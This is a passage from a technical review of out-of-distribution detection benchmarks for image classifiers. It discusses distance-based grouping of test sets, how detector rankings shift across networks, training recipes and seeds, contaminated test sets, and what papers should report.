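| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.70 | 0.0020 | 0.86 | 0.77 | mid |
| CIFAR-10 | Places | 0.64 | 0.0021 | 1.15 | 0.83 | far |
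| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.0009 | 0.80 | 0.73 | near |
| Tiny ImageNet | Places | 0.39 | 0.0014 | 0.98 | 0.76 | mid |
| Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | 0.79 | 0.0025 | 0.87 | 0.74 | far |

House numbers are in the mid group when CIFAR-10 is the ID data and in the far group when Tiny ImageNet is, while the reverse is true of Places. With CIFAR-10, house numbers have the largest Fréchet distance of all eight sets, but they are closer to the ID classes than Places is. With Tiny ImageNet, their Fréchet distance and KID differ so much from those of the other sets that house numbers form a group of their own.

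"Far" therefore mainly means unlike any ID class for the CIFAR datasets, but mainly a different overall distribution for Tiny ImageNet. The groups also depend on which OOD sets are included, because the choice of sets affects both the rescaling and the clustering. Adding a very unusual set could move the others into different groups.

The order of the OOD sets is fairly stable. Across three versions of CLIP, the rank correlations were at least 0.83 for every distance except text, where they averaged 0.58 and fell as low as −0.33. The correlation with the full ordering stayed at 0.85 or above when any one of the four distances was left out. A second clustering method, Ward's, gave the same three groups in all 12 combinations of ID dataset and CLIP version, and a third method did so in eight.

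The evidence for exactly three groups is weaker. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated clusters are, averaged 0.46 for three groups and 0.45 for two. On ImageNet, the same procedure gave two groups.

### Ranking 22 detectors within each group

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 detectors, half of which use the classifier's outputs and half its features. Their classifiers were VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways, and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned on the ID data.

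They ranked detectors by two measures of how many errors a system accepts as its threshold varies, AURC and AUGRC. AUGRC is the share of all images that are both wrong and accepted, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. They leave out ID images that the classifier gets wrong. If every OOD image counts as an error and $\pi$ is the share of OOD images in the test, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = \pi(1 - \pi)(1 - \text{AUROC}) + \frac{\pi^2}{2}$$

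For a given network and test set, AUGRC and AUROC rank detectors in the same order, but AURC may rank them differently.

To find the winners, they first use a Friedman test to check whether the detectors' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. They then compare each pair of detectors with a Conover test and look for groups in which no two detectors differ significantly. Suppose detector A has the best average rank and differs significantly from C, but B differs significantly from neither. A and B then form the top group.

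Reporting a top group is more informative than naming a single winner, but being left out of that group is weak evidence against a detector. The main analysis compares 22 detectors in 231 pairs and does not correct for making so many comparisons. With a correction, each top group keeps its original detectors but may gain others. The tests also treat AURC and AUGRC results as separate evidence, although the two measures are closely related, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

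The table shows the detectors that appeared most often in the top groups.

| Network | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | CTM, fDBD, energy | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| Vision transformer | No dominant family | Kernel PCA | pNML, Residual, ViM |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call CTM, fDBD and NNGuide geometry-aware detectors. The classifier has a weight vector for each class, and CTM measures the angle between an image's feature vector and the closest weight vector. fDBD averages the distances from the feature vector to the boundaries with other classes, then divides that average by the feature vector's distance from the average training vector. NNGuide combines the energy score with similarity to the nearest training images.

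On the convolutional network, margin-based scores (energy and maximum logit) perform best on near sets, and geometry-aware scores perform best on farther ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute this to the length of the feature vectors. Doubling a vector's length roughly doubles its logits but doesn't change the angle that CTM measures.

Suppose ID vectors have length 10 and lie within 25 degrees of their class's weight vector, which has length 1. Their top logits are between 9.1 and 10. A near-OOD image with a vector of length 6 at 20 degrees has a logit of 5.6, so maximum logit flags it, but CTM does not because the angle is within the ID range. A far-OOD image with a vector of length 25 at 60 degrees has a logit of 12.5, which is higher than any ID image's, so maximum logit misses it, but CTM flags it because the angle is far outside the ID range.

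This mechanism is plausible, but contrary to the paper's claim, the change in rankings does not "confirm" it, because the mechanism is meant to explain that change. Comparing the lengths of near and far vectors directly would be a better test. Energy and maximum logit are also not "consistently" replaced on far sets. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and VGG-13 as the network, energy alone dominated the mid group, while energy and NeCo, a feature-based detector, dominated the far group. The shift towards geometry is a tendency across ID datasets and does not hold for each of them.

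The vision transformer shows no such shift. The detectors that do best on it mostly measure how far a feature vector lies from the main directions of variation in the ID features. Kernel PCA measures the distance from a curved surface, Residual uses a flat one, and ViM combines the Residual score with energy. Kernel PCA was in the top group for three of the four ID datasets at mid distance. pNML instead estimates how easily retraining the last layer on an image could make each possible label fit.

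The choice of performance measure also matters somewhat. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier switched from AUGRC to FPR95, the AUGRC winner stayed in the top group in 83% of 48 cases. The top groups grew from 2.5 to 4.1 detectors on average, so FPR95 separated the detectors less clearly.

### What a two-way split hides

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated the ranking with OpenOOD's two categories, near and far. For VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, energy, maximum logit and NNGuide won in both. The two-category ranking therefore showed no effect of distance, although in the three-way analysis energy had won alone at mid distance and NeCo had been among the winners farther out.

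For CIFAR-100 on the vision transformer, eight detectors tied for first place in the far group of the two-way split. In the three-way split, kernel PCA alone came first at mid distance, and Residual and ViM tied for first at far distance.

The comparison is imperfect because the two-way version uses only OOD sets that appear in both benchmarks. It leaves out iSUN and both versions of LSUN, three of the four mid-distance sets for the CIFAR datasets. Some of the mid-distance winners may therefore have disappeared because the test sets they won on were left out.

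The eight-way tie is better evidence. For CIFAR-100, the far group contains Places and textures when the test sets are split three ways, and also house numbers when they are split two ways. With house numbers added, the tie grew from two detectors to eight, although the two-way analysis also left out two of the 22 detectors. Pooling test sets that favour different detectors can make it look as if no detector wins.

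### Where CLIP distance and the classifier disagree

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain that their groups can mislead because CLIP may not capture the difference that matters. CLIP is poor at telling apart aircraft variants or flower species, and similar models represent an industrial part better than a scratch on it. A set of damaged parts could therefore count as near-OOD even if a specialised classifier could easily detect the damage.

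CLIP's features may also capture differences that the classifier's features don't. A classifier that relies on texture, colour or background can assign high confidence to images that CLIP places far from the training data, if they share those cues with an ID class. Detectors would then fail as if the set were near. A near set can also be easy to detect if those cues change slightly. Two OOD sets in the same group can therefore differ in difficulty and favour different detectors.

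Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether the degree of neural collapse in a classifier can be used to predict which detectors will do best. In a strongly collapsed network, images of the same class have almost identical feature vectors, and the class averages are evenly spaced and line up with the classifier's weights. VGG-13 was much more collapsed than the vision transformer. Detector rankings also tended to be similar on networks with similar collapse measurements, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70.

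They then used eight such measurements from VGG-13 networks to learn which detectors to recommend for ResNet-18, another convolutional network. They gave each ResNet-18 one shortlist of about eight detectors for all three distance groups, using no information about the OOD data. They scored each shortlist by how far its best detector fell short of the best of all 22 detectors.

| Group | Best single detector (CTM) | Recommended shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size |
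|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 0.93 | 1.46 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Far | 2.57 | 0.50 | 1.43 |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report reductions of 55% to 80% compared with CTM (lower is better), but a shortlist has about eight chances to include a good detector, and random shortlists achieve 54% to 81% of the same improvement. The collapse measurements do help, since the recommended shortlists beat the random ones in every group. But this advantage disappeared on ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, so the method seems useful only between closely related convolutional networks.

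### Zero-shot detectors change places without a change in distance

A vision-language model such as CLIP can classify images without being trained on the classes, by comparing each image with the written class names. Zero-shot detectors use the resulting similarities. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (July 2026), De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues tested seven of these detectors on 17 ID datasets. With CLIP, every detector had an FPR95 of at least 89% on its worst ID dataset.

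They also compared three vision-language models in 13 settings. Among five detectors that use no outside vocabulary, replacing only the model changed the winner in 7 settings. In a narrower comparison of detectors that use only whole-image similarities, the winner still changed in 5 settings after controls. The winner was usually clear, as the estimated probability that it was truly the best exceeded 0.95 in 33 of the 39 combinations of setting and model. A distance computed with a fixed encoder would be the same for all three models, so it could not predict these changes.

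De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by two kinds of evidence. *Level* is the similarity $\ell_c$ between an image and its best-matching class name $c$. *Sharpness* is how far that best match exceeds the average match:

$$\max_c \ell_c - \operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c$$

Suppose an ID photograph of a bird has similarities of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.31 to the names of three bird species, and an OOD photograph of a car has 0.22, 0.18 and 0.17. The bird has the higher level (0.33 against 0.22), but the car has the higher sharpness (0.03 against 0.01). A detector based on level correctly ranks the bird as more likely to be ID, while one based on sharpness ranks the car higher.

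Maximum logit uses level. MCM, the vision-language version of maximum softmax probability, uses almost only sharpness, because softmax ignores anything added equally to every similarity. If $s$ is the sharpness, MCM's score for $K$ class names at a high temperature $T$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{s}{T}\right)$$

On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, maximum logit had an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 23% for MCM. On ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are much more varied, sharpness was more useful, because ID images usually had one clear match and far-OOD images had none.

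Even the number of class names affects how the detectors rank. De la Jara and colleagues kept the OOD sets fixed and used random subsets of ImageNet's classes as ID data. As the number of classes grew, maximum logit fell further behind MCM. One likely reason is that with more names, an OOD image is more likely to match one well by accident, which raises its maximum logit.

Another detector, NegLabel, compares images with extra words from WordNet as well as with the ID class names. Its FPR95 was 13.1 percentage points better than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points worse on MNIST. The extra words overlapped by about 90% across these datasets, so they suited some ID datasets much better than others.

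To check their explanation, De la Jara and colleagues built a wrapper that accepts an image only if it scores as familiar enough on the original detector, on level and on sharpness. The wrapper reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Replacing level and sharpness with entropy or random noise did not give the same gains. This supports the idea that the two signals complement each other, but De la Jara and colleagues did not test whether either becomes more useful as distance grows.

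### The same images with a different training recipe

To see how much the network matters, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger changed only its training in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (January 2026). They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The tests used eight OOD sets in four categories: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and pictures of clothing) and synthetic (artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures).

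The table shows FPR95 on iNaturalist's plants and animals for four training recipes. MixUp blends pairs of training images, CutMix pastes part of one image onto another, and TorchVision 2 combines both with other techniques. The ReAct detector caps unusually large feature values before computing its score.

| Training recipe | ImageNet accuracy | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
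| Original | 76.2% | 31% | 17% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 58% | 40% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 71% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 78% | 89% |

ReAct was far better than maximum logit on the original network but clearly worse on the most accurate one. The ID data, OOD data and architecture were the same for every network, so a distance computed with a fixed encoder would also be the same.

ReAct relies on OOD images producing lower but more variable feature values than ID images, as they do in the original network. The newer training recipes change that pattern. Krumpl and colleagues found that detectors based on distances or on broader feature statistics, such as the nearest-neighbour detector, were more stable. For example, fDBD's AUROC was on average only about 2 percentage points lower than on the original network.

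In these results, average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the level of the original network, then fell slightly as newer training recipes raised accuracy further. This only partly supports the earlier suggestion that a more accurate classifier makes detection easier.

### How much of the reordering distance accounts for

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among the network, the detector and the OOD category. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other.

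| Source of variation | Share of variation in AUROC |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2% |
| Network | 9.7% |
| Network and category together | 3.4% |
| Detector | 7.1% |
| Detector and network together | 21.1% |
| Detector and category together | 5.3% |
| All three together | 8.7% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The OOD category has the largest effect on the scores. But the effects in the first three rows raise or lower all detectors' scores equally, and the effect in the fourth gives each detector a constant advantage or disadvantage. Only interactions that involve the detector can change how the detectors rank, and these account for 35% of the variation. Of that 35%, 60% comes from the interaction between detector and network, 15% from the interaction between detector and category, and 25% from the interaction among all three.

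The three-way interaction is probably mostly noise, since its F-statistic is 1.16 and noise alone would give about 1. After the amount expected from noise is subtracted from each interaction, the training recipe accounts for about three quarters of the reordering and the OOD category for about a fifth. That fifth depends heavily on digits and clothing, the extreme category. When Krumpl and colleagues left this category out, the interaction between detector and category fell from 5.3% to 2.6% of all variation, while the one between detector and network hardly changed, at 19.8%.

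The estimate of a fifth is rough and comes from one architecture and one ID dataset. The 56 recipes were deliberately diverse and included adversarial training, which few practitioners use, so the recipe's share might be smaller in a more typical collection of networks. The categories are also based on judgements about similarity, and measured distances might predict the order better.

The estimate also captures little about how the datasets differ. Digits and photographs of textures can both be far from ImageNet, but in different ways. When the best detector differs between OOD sets in the same category, the analysis counts this as unexplained variation, so the subtraction above may have removed some real effects along with the noise.

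None of these four studies varied the kind of difference while holding both distance and the network fixed, so we don't know how much of the reordering it explains. It can decide the winner, as in the text experiments of Arora and colleagues, where the best detector usually depended on whether the meaning or the background had changed. For images, the safest conclusion is that distance predicts a change of winner only for a given network. On VGG-13, moving from near to far sets tended to favour geometry-aware detectors, but on the vision transformer the same distances gave different winners.

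## Whether detector results are comparable without a reported distance

A detector's score depends on how different the ID and OOD data are, and papers test on different dataset pairs. When one paper reports a higher AUROC than another, the cause may be an easier pair rather than a better detector. A reader can't rule this out without knowing how far apart the datasets in each pair are.

A detector's score can depend heavily on the OOD test set. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023), ODIN's AUROC ranged from about 0.57 to 1.00 across 150 OOD sets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data throughout. The gaps between leading detectors are usually much smaller. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023) lists the two best detectors in eight comparisons from the first version of OpenOOD, and the best never leads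 the second by more than 0.025. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in how more than 100 papers paired ID and OOD datasets.

A gap between two papers' detector results is poor evidence on its own that one detector is better. But it doesn't follow that results are comparable only if the papers report a distance. That conclusion confuses the claim that a distance is necessary for comparing detectors with the claim that it is sufficient for comparing them across test sets.

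Neither claim seems to have a clear advocate in print. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark for tabular medical records, comes closest to arguing that a reported distance is necessary. It holds that the distance between ID and OOD data "plays an important role" in detection performance and that comparisons should consider it. But it does so by splitting one dataset by a feature such as gender for a near-OOD test and using a different dataset for a far-OOD test, neither of which requires measuring distance. Mukhoti and colleagues did complain that "near" and "far" mean little without a measure, but their complaint was about the labels rather than about comparing detectors.

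There is even less evidence that reporting a distance is enough to make results comparable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who grouped OOD sets by CLIP distance, call that distance a proxy and accept that two sets in the same group can differ in difficulty. They also describe, but haven't run, a test that would group the sets by how well detectors do on other models and compare those groups with the CLIP ones.

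### An invented example with two papers

Suppose paper A reports an AUROC of 0.95 for its new detector, and paper B reports 0.90 for a different one. Both papers use the same ID data and network, but different OOD sets. From these scores alone, A's detector looks better.

Now suppose both papers also report a Fréchet distance, computed with the same encoder and sample size. The distance is 40 for A's OOD set and 10 for B's, with an ID-to-ID reference of 2. A's test was probably easier, so the gap of 0.05 is no longer a good reason to prefer A's detector. It isn't a reason to prefer B's either, because nobody has run A's detector on B's OOD set or B's detector on A's. The table shows three ways those missing results could turn out.

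| | A, distant set (published) | A, close set | B, distant set | B, close set (published) | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.90 | B on both |
| Case 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | A on both |
| Case 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.90 | A on the distant set, B on the close one |

In all three cases, both detectors do better on the distant set, as expected from the distances. The published scores and distances are compatible with each case.

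Estimating B's missing score from a third detector's results requires assuming that B's detector gains as much from distance as the third detector does. Suppose the third detector has an AUROC of 0.80 at a distance of 10 and 0.95 at a distance of 40. Adding the same 0.15 to B's score of 0.90 gives 1.05, which is impossible because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Converting the scores to standard normal quantiles, adding the difference there, and converting back gives 0.98, which is possible.

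Real detectors don't gain equally from the same change of test set. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, replacing the 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes with cropped LSUN photographs raised AUROC on the DenseNet by 0.184 for ODIN but only 0.080 for maximum softmax probability. An adjustment estimated from one of these detectors would be wrong by about 0.10 for the other, which is twice the gap between papers A and B.

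A common baseline helps because it shows how hard each test was for at least one detector. If maximum softmax probability scored 0.94 on A's set and 0.75 on B's, B's detector improved on it by much more. But improvement over a baseline also depends on the test. For example, ODIN's lead over maximum softmax probability fell almost to zero on the held-out classes.

### Shared test sets

Comparing detectors does not always require a reported distance. The main alternative is for everyone to use the same test sets. OpenOOD v1.5 fixes the ID images, the OOD images, the standard networks and a separate set of OOD images for tuning. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD group, the nearest-neighbour detector has an AUROC of 0.906 and maximum softmax probability has 0.880. These scores can be compared without knowing the distance because it is the same for both detectors. Any paper can do the same on a smaller scale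 by running rival detectors on its own pairs of ID and OOD datasets.

The difficulty comes when someone applies the result to other data. The table shows AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues for three detectors that work on an already trained classifier.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
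| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

A user who picked ASH for its excellent ImageNet results would get much worse results on CIFAR-10 than with the simplest detector. Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of a clear winner partly on inconsistent evaluation. This can't be the direct cause, since they evaluated every method the same way and still found no winner. They may mean that researchers had designed the methods around different test sets, which is more plausible.

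In their own small experiment outside classification, they applied three detectors to a network that estimates people's ages from photographs of faces. Maximum softmax probability did better than energy on textures, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.45, but worse on photographs of places, with 0.40 against 0.64. This reversal is another reason for caution, because OpenOOD puts both OOD sets in the same far group for its CIFAR benchmarks.

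Results are worse still in materials science. In *MOOD*, detectors that do well on photographs performed close to chance on crystals. The benchmark's way of dividing the data does not fully explain this, because *MOOD* also used three other ways of splitting crystals from an earlier study, and the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors stayed within about 0.05 of chance on the two properties tested.

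To apply a benchmark result to new data, a user has to judge which benchmark data resemble the new data, and that requires at least a rough measure of difference. This is the strongest argument for reporting distances. But measuring the distance to new OOD data requires a sample of them, and a user who has a sample can run the detectors on it directly. De la Jara and colleagues similarly recommend retesting detectors whenever the ID data or the model changes, and reporting the worst result across ID datasets as well as the average.

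A reported distance is more useful to someone who can't run the detector, perhaps because its code isn't public. It can also help a user who has only in-distribution (ID) data, who can measure how far their data lie from each benchmark's ID data and give more weight to the closer benchmark.

### OOD sets that contain ID objects

Fixed test sets can also contain objects from the training classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet and found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species. The figure was 41.6% for SSB-hard, which OpenOOD v1.5 includes in its near-OOD group for ImageNet.

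A detector that correctly accepts a familiar object loses marks for it on such a set. Let $c$ be the share of the OOD set that is really ID, and let $A$ be the detector's AUROC on the images that are really OOD. If the detector scores the misplaced images like any other ID images, its measured AUROC is

$$(1 - c)\,A + \frac{c}{2}$$

With $c = 0.416$, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.79 and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 gets 0.68. The perfect detector loses more, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise found that the misplaced images lower the scores of better detectors more. They built NINCO as a replacement and checked its images by hand. OpenOOD v1.5 uses NINCO alongside SSB-hard.

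This may partly explain why the supervised probe of Long and colleagues (2026) did so much better than ordinary detectors on SSB-hard. The probe can learn to recognise where an image comes from, whereas a good detector should accept a familiar object from any source, so the comparison may make the detectors look worse than they are.

A distance would not reveal that an OOD set is contaminated with ID samples. In another invented example, the data have a single feature, which follows $N(0, 1)$ in the ID data. One OOD set is contaminated, with 40% of its values drawn from the ID distribution and the rest from $N(2, 1)$. Another is clean and follows $N(1.26, 1)$. Both have a squared Fréchet distance of 1.6 from the ID data. A detector that uses the value itself as its score has an AUROC of 0.75 on the contaminated set and 0.81 on the clean one. Its AUROC on the contaminated set rises to 0.92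 when the ID values are removed from that set.

### Random seeds and training details

Even on a clean, shared test set, detector results vary when the network changes in ways that most papers don't mention. Szyc and colleagues trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. Its classification accuracy stayed near 92.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. They then ran seven detectors on each network. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC for each of five detectors.

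| Detector | House numbers: mean AUROC | Spread | Rank | CIFAR-100: mean AUROC | Spread | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.77 | 0.50 | 1 to 7 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 4 to 7 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.78 | 0.23 | 4 to 7 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 4 to 6 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.86 | 0.03 | 1 to 3 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Maximum logit | 0.84 | 0.05 | 1 to 5 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Energy | 0.84 | 0.05 | 2 to 6 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 1 |

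On house numbers, the nearest-neighbour detector ranked first of the seven with one seed and last with another. Distance can't explain this, because both runs used the same pair of datasets.

The choice of implementation and random seed had similar effects. Three public implementations of a ResNet with about 100 layers gave maximum logit AUROCs of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.89 on house numbers. For a text classifier based on BERT, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability varied by 0.36 over eight seeds. By contrast, the choice of images from an OOD dataset made little difference. Over 100 random draws of 10,000 images, no AUROC varied by more than 0.015.

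Szyc and colleagues say that a researcher could get almost any ranking just by choosing the seed, but their own results don't support this for every pair of datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, energy, maximum logit and maximum softmax probability took the first three places in the same order with all ten seeds. The detectors that use the network's features were the unstable ones, on both pairs.

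The size of the effect probably also depends on the network and how it is trained. In OpenOOD v1.5, the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10's far-OOD group had a standard deviation of only 0.001 over three training runs. Three runs are few, and the AUROC is averaged over four OOD sets, one of them house numbers. But if the AUROC on house numbers had varied as much as Szyc and colleagues found, that set alone would have given the average a standard deviation of about 0.04. Without results from several runs, a reader therefore can't tell whether a published ranking is stable or meaningless. Szyc and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals, but admit that retraining large models many times is expensive.

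### Tuning on the data used for the test

Two detectors can be evaluated on the same test set even though one was trained on data more similar to it. In OpenOOD v1.5, outlier exposure has the highest AUROC on CIFAR-100's near-OOD group, at 0.883, compared with 0.803 for maximum softmax probability. On the far-OOD group, its AUROC is 0.814, slightly below the nearest-neighbour detector's 0.824. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the training outliers, which are similar to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets.

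Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test that guards against this. They call it OD-test, and it uses three datasets instead of two:

1. Train whatever the detector needs on the ID data.
2. Use one outlier dataset to choose the detector's threshold and other settings.
3. Measure how accurately the detector separates new ID images from a different outlier dataset.
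4. Repeat this for all suitable combinations of datasets and average the results.

Their simplest example is an ordinary classifier trained to separate the ID data from one outlier dataset. It was almost always right on new images from those two datasets, but its accuracy averaged 68% on an unfamiliar outlier dataset, where guessing would give 50%. This is because it had learned only to tell the two training datasets apart. Even ODIN, the best method on larger and more varied images, averaged below 80%.

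These accuracies look worse than the AUROCs in other papers partly because accuracy depends on a threshold. A detector can rank images well and still classify them poorly if the threshold chosen on one outlier dataset doesn't suit another. An accuracy of 68% is therefore not equivalent to an AUROC of 0.68, though it is fair to count threshold failures against a detector, since it needs a threshold when deployed.

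Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of a reported AUROC comes from recognising the test dataset. They split every OOD dataset in half. Following the usual procedure, they fitted a detector on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other. They then fitted the detector on halves of all the other OOD datasets instead, and tested it on the same images. The difference between the two AUROCs is what the detector gained from having seen that dataset. The table shows averages over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 networks.

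| What they fitted with OOD data | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, chosen on a separate validation dataset | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| One constant, chosen on the test dataset | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| A weight for each of 13 scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
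| A weight for every feature of the network | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting a weight for every feature (last row) gives an apparently excellent AUROC of 0.945. On a dataset the detector hasn't seen, the AUROC is 0.747, which is worse than using no OOD data at all. On ImageNet, the fit helps with unseen datasets, but much less than the usual procedure suggests.

The test images are new in both procedures, so the gain from having seen the dataset isn't ordinary overfitting, in which a detector memorises individual images. The gain also doesn't depend mainly on the number of weights. Lee and Kang compared two fits that use the same distances from an image to each class centre. One fit gets the distances in a fixed order, so it can learn, for example, that images from one OOD set tend to lie near a particular class. The other gets them sorted by size, which hides which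 class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the gain was 0.083 with the fixed order and 0.031 with sorting. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.168 with the fixed order and 0.068 with sorting.

For linear detectors, they also give a formula that separates the effect of distance from that of direction. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the centre of the ID data to the centre of OOD dataset $t$, adjusted for the spread of the data. A detector fitted on that dataset points straight along $\Delta_t$. A detector fitted on the other datasets points along their average displacement, at an angle $\theta_t$ to it. Measured in units of spread, the separation lost on the unseen dataset is

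$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

Suppose the displacement has a length of 2. A detector that points straight along it has an AUROC of 0.92, which falls to 0.76 at an angle of 60 degrees and to 0.50 at 90 degrees. The length $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert$ is itself a dataset distance, and it is the same in all three cases, so only the angle explains the difference. On the ImageNet networks, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses. The formula assumes that ID and OOD data have the same spread, so it describes more flexible detectors only loosely.

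Lee and Kang found that choosing one constant on a separate validation dataset, as intended in OpenOOD v1.5, produced no false gain. Choosing it on the test dataset produced a gain of 0.005 on ImageNet and 0.015 on CIFAR-100. ODIN's original tuning, which set two constants separately for each OOD set, may have had a similarly modest effect. The main concern is detectors that fit many weights to OOD data.

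### What a paper should report

A distance is cheap to compute once the features are available, and it can warn readers that two tests weren't alike. For that, other researchers have to be able to reproduce it and interpret it. A paper that reports one should include:

- The encoder, including its exact version and how the images were resized.

- The estimator, meaning the full formula and its settings, such as the kernel and width for MMD.

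- The number of inputs from each dataset, and how much the distance varies between random samples. *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (2023) compares text datasets by averaging 400 similarities. That sounds like plenty, but they come from only 20 texts on each side, so a few unusual texts could change the result.

- The distance between two ID samples of the same size, as a reference.

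- At least two measures that capture different things, such as one for the datasets as a whole and one for how close the OOD images come to individual ID classes. If the two measures disagree, as they did for house numbers and Places, no single ranking from near to far is safe.

- A check for overlap. The simplest is to look at a random sample of the OOD set and count the inputs that belong to ID classes. Finding none in 100 still leaves room for a true share of about 3%. Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute. When De la Jara and colleagues set a similarity threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in the traditional OOD sets passed it too. They note that this doesn't show how many of those images really contain ID objects.

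- Any OOD data used for training or tuning, with its distance from each test set. Two detectors with the same score aren't equally good if one of them had already seen similar outliers.

- Results for each OOD dataset and for several training runs, including those of a standard baseline. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, lists the best detector for each of nine kinds of anomaly. The AUROCs average 0.89, but they range from 0.64 for one change in how the environment responds to the agent's actions to 0.999 for random noise in what the agent observes.

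Readers can also work out their own averages from separate results. CIFAR-100 has two near-OOD and four far-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5, so averaging the two group means gives each near set twice the weight of a far set. Lee and Kang found that the choice of averaging method alone moved their CIFAR-100 results by more than 0.01, a larger difference than the gap between first and second place in six of the eight OpenOOD comparisons.

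AUROC also doesn't measure how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. If every ID input scores 0.50 and every OOD input scores 0.51, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a tiny drift in the scores would make the threshold useless. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) proposes an additional metric, the area under the threshold curve, that penalises such poor separation. If a paper published the score of every test input, readers could compute this or any other metric.
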